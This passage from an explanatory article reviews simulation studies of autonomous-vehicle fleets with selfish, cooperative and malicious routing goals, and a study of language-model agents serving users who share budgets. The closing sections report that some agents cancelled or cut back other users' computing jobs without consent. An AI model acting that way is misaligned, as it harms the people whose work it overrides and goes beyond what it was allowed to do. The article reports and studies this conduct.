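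*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a simulation with 1,000 drivers and two routes. The human drivers learned from their own trips for 200 days and kept adapting after a centrally routed fleet replaced some of them. A small selfish fleet sent all its cars down one route, which helped the fleet and hurt the human drivers. With a large fleet, both groups gained, but the human drivers gained more. Human drivers who judged travel times accurately were harder to exploit because they left fewer fast roads underused.

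When Jamróz and colleagues set the fleet to minimise everyone's travel time, its cars took longer and human drivers took less time, unless the fleet was very large. A fleet set to delay human drivers could make travel times oscillate and end up slowing everyone.

### Six fleets in one town

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), AVs learn to pursue such goals instead of following routes computed by an operator. The study simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with three possible routes each. After 1,000 days, AVs replaced 377 of the drivers, each with its own neural network trained by deep Q-learning on its own experience. The remaining human drivers did not learn during the next 3,000 days, then learned alongside the AVs for another 2,000.

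A different reward formula defines each of the six behaviours. The table compares average trips at the end with those before the switch, over three runs. A positive number means trips became shorter.

| Behaviour | What each AV tries to minimise | AVs | Human drivers | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own time | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Collaborative | Half its own time, half the AVs' average | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
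| Social | Half its own time, half everybody's average | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Competitive | Twice its own time, minus the human drivers' average | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Altruistic | Everybody's average | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious | Minus the human drivers' average | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The first four fleets had almost the same effect, although their goals range from helping human drivers to slowing them down. This is probably because their rewards use average travel times. Each average covers the cars that set off within five minutes of the AV, which can be a few hundred. If an AV's choice changes its own trip by a minute, the average changes by a fraction of a second. An AV whose reward includes its own travel time therefore learns almost entirely from that time, whatever else the reward includes.

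The altruistic AVs had only the faint signal to learn from. Their own trips became 23% longer, while the human drivers' trips became only about 0.25% shorter, and travel in the town as a whole was slower. This poor result is another case of the credit assignment problem, so it is weak evidence of what well-trained altruists could achieve.

### Rewarding AVs for sparing others

An AV's marginal cost is a much clearer signal than an average because it includes only the delay that this AV causes. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) added it to the AVs' rewards in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*. They calculated it by rerunning each simulated day once without each AV.

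The test network has two routes and 22 drivers, 10 of whom become AVs. Where the routes meet, traffic on the shorter one must give way to traffic on the longer one. Everybody takes the shorter route in both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, so the only way cooperation can help the AVs is by helping them find this outcome.

The table gives average trip times in seconds after training, first for the AVs and then for the human drivers. UCB is a simple independent method that keeps an average reward for each route and adds a bonus for routes it has rarely tried.

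| Algorithm | Training | Own travel time only | Plus delay to other AVs | Plus delay to everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Independent | 65.7 / 65.1 | 57.9 / 51.7 | 57.9 / 51.2 |
| IQL | Independent | 64.1 / 70.3 | 56.8 / 50.9 | 59.2 / 51.7 |
| MAPPO | Joint | 62.0 / 64.4 | 57.8 / 51.9 | 57.7 / 51.1 |

Including marginal cost in the reward saved the AVs 4 to 8 seconds and the human drivers 12 to 20. Joint training made much less difference. MAPPO's vehicles were 2 to 4 seconds faster than the others when all learned from their own travel time, but they were not clearly faster once the reward included marginal cost.

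It also hardly mattered whether the AVs counted the delay to everybody or only to other AVs, because the two goals coincide on this network. An AV on the longer route makes cars on the shorter one wait, including both AVs and human drivers. In one round, a single AV on the longer route delayed another AV by 21 seconds. The test therefore can't show what happens when reducing delay for AVs increases it for human drivers.

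The AVs in this test were close to pure altruists. Psarou and colleagues capped the delay to each of the other drivers at 1 point and multiplied the sum by 200. An AV therefore loses 152 points for delaying one driver by one second, but only about 60 for its own trip of about a minute. They argue that the marginal-cost term leaves the equilibria unchanged, but their proof assumes that whatever is better for the AV is also better for the others. That is true on this network but not on Pigou's roads, where a driver who moves to the wide road loses time but saves time for others.

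In a brief test in St. Arnoult, with 10 AVs among 111 vehicles and 300 days of learning, the AVs' combined travel time fell by 7.2 seconds out of 1,855 when they considered everyone's delay. One car accounted for 7.1 of those seconds.

### The price of cooperating in Ingolstadt

The 2026 study of Ingolstadt and Provins by Psarou and colleagues is a stronger test, because equilibrium and optimum need not coincide there. Each AV was penalized for its own travel time plus β times the delay it caused everybody else. An AV with β = 0 is selfish, and β = 1 gives the full difference reward. In Ingolstadt, with 40% AVs and β = 0.1, Psarou and colleagues also tried giving the mixed reward to only some of the AVs. The table shows how much shorter trips were than before the AVs arrived.

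| AVs with the mixed reward | Human drivers | All AVs | AVs with the mixed reward | Selfish AVs | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | +3.74% | – | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | +3.79% | – | +0.88% |
| The 40% with most influence | −1.25% | +3.78% | +3.30% | +4.10% | +0.76% |
| The 10% with most influence | −1.50% | +3.78% | −0.18% | +4.21% | +0.61% |
| A random 10% | −1.60% | +3.75% | +3.45% | +3.78% | +0.54% |

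When all AVs had the mixed reward, the human drivers' loss shrank by 0.6 points, or about a second and a half on a trip of a little over four minutes. The change was about three times the spread between the three runs. Psarou and colleagues write that the AVs also benefited, but the AVs' gain rose by only 0.05 points, far less than the spread of about 0.7 between runs.

Larger weights helped the human drivers a little more but made the overall result worse. At a weight of 0.2, the human drivers gained another 0.1 points, the AVs lost 1.3 and the total gain fell to about 0.4%, below that of the selfish fleet. In theory the total should improve up to a weight of 1, so the problem is probably in the learning. Removing one car from a detailed simulation slightly changes hundreds of other trips, for instance because someone now just misses a green light. The marginal cost adds up all these changes,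 which makes it noisy, and a larger weight amplifies the noise along with the signal.

The random 10% give the cleanest measure of how much an individual loses by cooperating, because those 41 cars had the same kinds of trip as the rest of the fleet. They gained 3.45%, while their selfish neighbours gained 3.78%. The difference is less than a second per trip and could easily come from variation between runs.

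In the row for the 10% of AVs with the most influence, the loss from cooperating appears far larger, at over four points. However, Psarou and colleagues picked those cars because total travel time varied most with their choice of route, so they probably had unusual trips, perhaps through the busiest junctions. They may have little to gain under any reward. The fleet's average supports this reading. If a tenth of the AVs had lost four points by cooperating, the average should have dropped by about 0.4 points unless the other AVs gained as much in total, but it stayed at 3.78%.

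### Clubs that shut others out

In a user equilibrium, no driver can gain by switching alone, but several drivers may still gain by switching together. Human drivers can rarely arrange this, but connected vehicles could. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) gives an example with 10 AVs, 5 human drivers and two routes that meet at a traffic light. If everybody takes the shorter route, the result is again both a user equilibrium and a system optimum.

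The light adapts to demand. Once at least two cars take the longer route, its green phase grows from 19 to 31 seconds and the shorter route's shrinks from 21 to 9, so a club can trigger the change but a single car can't. The table shows the travel times, in seconds, as cars 1, 5 and 6 switch together and others respond.

| Car | Everybody on the shorter route | Cars 1, 5 and 6 switch | Car 0 joins them | A human driver joins too |
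|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 52 | 53 | 57 |
| 5 | 59 | 52 | 53 | 52 |
| 6 | 59 | 57 | 57 | 56 |
| 0 | 27 | 77 | 53 | 54 |
| 7 | 51 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Average of the 10 AVs | 48.3 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 59.9 |

Car 0 loses the most from the group's cooperation, and joining the group recovers only half of that loss. Car 7 would also gain by joining the original three, but if car 0 is already a member, car 7's trip would take 71 seconds inside the group instead of 60 outside it, so it leaves again. In the last column, no AV would gain by switching on its own. The three original members are still slightly better off than at the start, but the average AV trip is 24% longer.

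With a fixed light, no such club can form at an equilibrium. Its last member to drive through would have found the road even emptier by switching alone, and at an equilibrium no driver gains by switching alone. Psarou and colleagues found clubs under 244 combinations of green times and traffic levels, all on this one small network. A real club would also need someone who knows everybody's travel times under each possible combination, such as a fleet operator that simulates the next day's traffic overnight.

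### Fleets that compete for customers

If drivers can join or leave a fleet, its operator has an incentive to make joining more attractive than driving alone, and it can do this by making travel worse for drivers outside the fleet. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, analyse this incentive mathematically for parallel routes.

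In an example with two identical roads, each road takes x/1000 minutes when x cars are on it. Of 1,000 drivers, 700 like automated driving, so a minute of it feels like 0.6 minutes to them. The other 300 dislike it, and a minute feels like 1.2. If the operator splits the cars evenly, every trip takes 0.5 minutes. That feels like 0.6 minutes to the drivers who dislike automated driving, so they leave and drive themselves in 0.5.

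To keep them, the operator can send 700 cars down one road and 300 down the other, and toss a coin in secret each morning to decide which road gets the 700. The enthusiasts always travel on the busier road and the sceptics on the emptier one.

| Choice | Real travel time | How it feels |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast in the fleet | 0.7 minutes | 0.42 minutes |
| Sceptic in the fleet | 0.3 minutes | 0.36 minutes |
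| Driver outside the fleet | 0.3 or 0.7 minutes, 0.5 on average | 0.5 minutes |

Everybody now prefers the fleet, although the total has risen from 500 to 580 minutes. The coin toss is essential because an outsider would take the other road if the crowd always took the same one. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that where people differ in their attitudes to automated driving, an operator that maximises its market share should vary its routes strongly and unpredictably. They warn that people who keep driving themselves would have to leave much earlier to be sure of arriving on time. The result rests on theory and small worked scenarios, and no operator is known to route cars this way.

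### Faster and slower learners

One group of users can also disadvantage another without any cooperation, by learning faster. In their 2026 study, Michailidis and colleagues assigned different learning rates to two groups of 100 commuters with different starting points. The average rate was always 0.2, and one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, for example at rates of 0.33 and 0.07. They assume that the rates represent real advantages such as better information or more time to try alternatives, and cite evidence that poorer people explore less.

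On the two-origin Braess network, the group that learned faster had shorter trips once the extra link opened, and the gap widened as the difference in learning rates grew. Total travel time was about the same as with equal rates, so a planner who looked only at the total would have missed the gap. The shortcut is never slower on such a network, and faster learners find it sooner and use it more, which slows the routes the others are still taking.

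In the Amsterdam metro model, commuters from the west have higher travel costs at equilibrium than those from the east. Each extension narrows the gap, from 27.0 before the North–South line to 13.8 with it and 4.5 after a further link. With the North–South line in place, western commuters had higher costs than at equilibrium whenever eastern commuters learned faster. After the further link, some combinations of learning rates kept the total cost permanently above the optimum, although equilibrium and optimum coincide in this model.

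Several of the AV studies take this inequality to its limit, since their human drivers stop learning on the day the AVs arrive.

### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents acting for people who share a calendar or a budget. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent, the coordinator, serve all of them. The agents are ready-made language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They receive written requests, use software tools and, in most of the tests, can message one another. The study shows what can go wrong when separate agents serve separate interests, but it offers no evidence about reinforcement learning in groups because the agents do not learn during it.

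The study covers 77 scenarios, most of them run 20 times, in four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all the jobs they want to run. In the second, four programmers need a limited number of test machines before a release deadline. In the third, patients compete for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, groups order food or book a trip together.

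| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everybody | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline: value of finished fixes, relative to the best possible | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: urgent and displaced patients both booked | Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
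| | Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

In the group orders, one user had a special wish, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled this wish about twice as often as the separate agents did. Without messages, the teams sharing a budget reached only 7% and 2% of the best value. At the clinic, however, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

Conflicting interests explain only part of the gap, because the coordinator also sees every request and knows it is responsible for the decision. Many separate agents never acted. As teams sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The most effective remedies gave agents information or responsibility while keeping a separate agent for each user. With stricter booking instructions, Opus 5 teams at the clinic rose from 71% to 95%, compared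 with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading messages they had already received. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without the block.

### Who could require cooperation

Separate agents may also treat one another badly. In the computing-budget setting, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, so scoring runs by total value would not penalise it. Each team used a single model, so these results don't show how an agent that avoids interfering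 would fare among agents that interfere.

On Pigou's roads, considerate drivers spend a full minute on the wide road, while the others get shorter trips because of the space they leave. A company that offered such routing would be selling its customers slower trips than non-customers get. It could order its own cars to cooperate, but its customers could leave, and every departure would lengthen the selfish drivers' trips and undo part of the gain from cooperation. The designers of Q-learners on the Braess network faced a similar temptation to abandon the settings that were best for the group.

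A city could make cooperation a condition for operating a fleet. Jamróz and colleagues conclude from simulations that some regulation may become indispensable, and Psarou and colleagues suggest monitoring the routes of groups of vehicles to detect clubs, with safeguards for privacy. The city would not need to route the cars itself. Yi and Wei prove that when delay rises in proportion to traffic or ever more steeply, AVs that each minimise total delay on their own reach the same equilibrium as a centrally controlled fleet.

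A rule for AVs alone would leave human drivers free to take up the space that the AVs give up, and in Yi and Wei's direct-road example, total travel time can then rise. A marginal-cost toll on every car, human-driven or autonomous, removes the advantage of choosing routes selfishly. But all drivers then have to pay, including those who never chose to share the road with a fleet.
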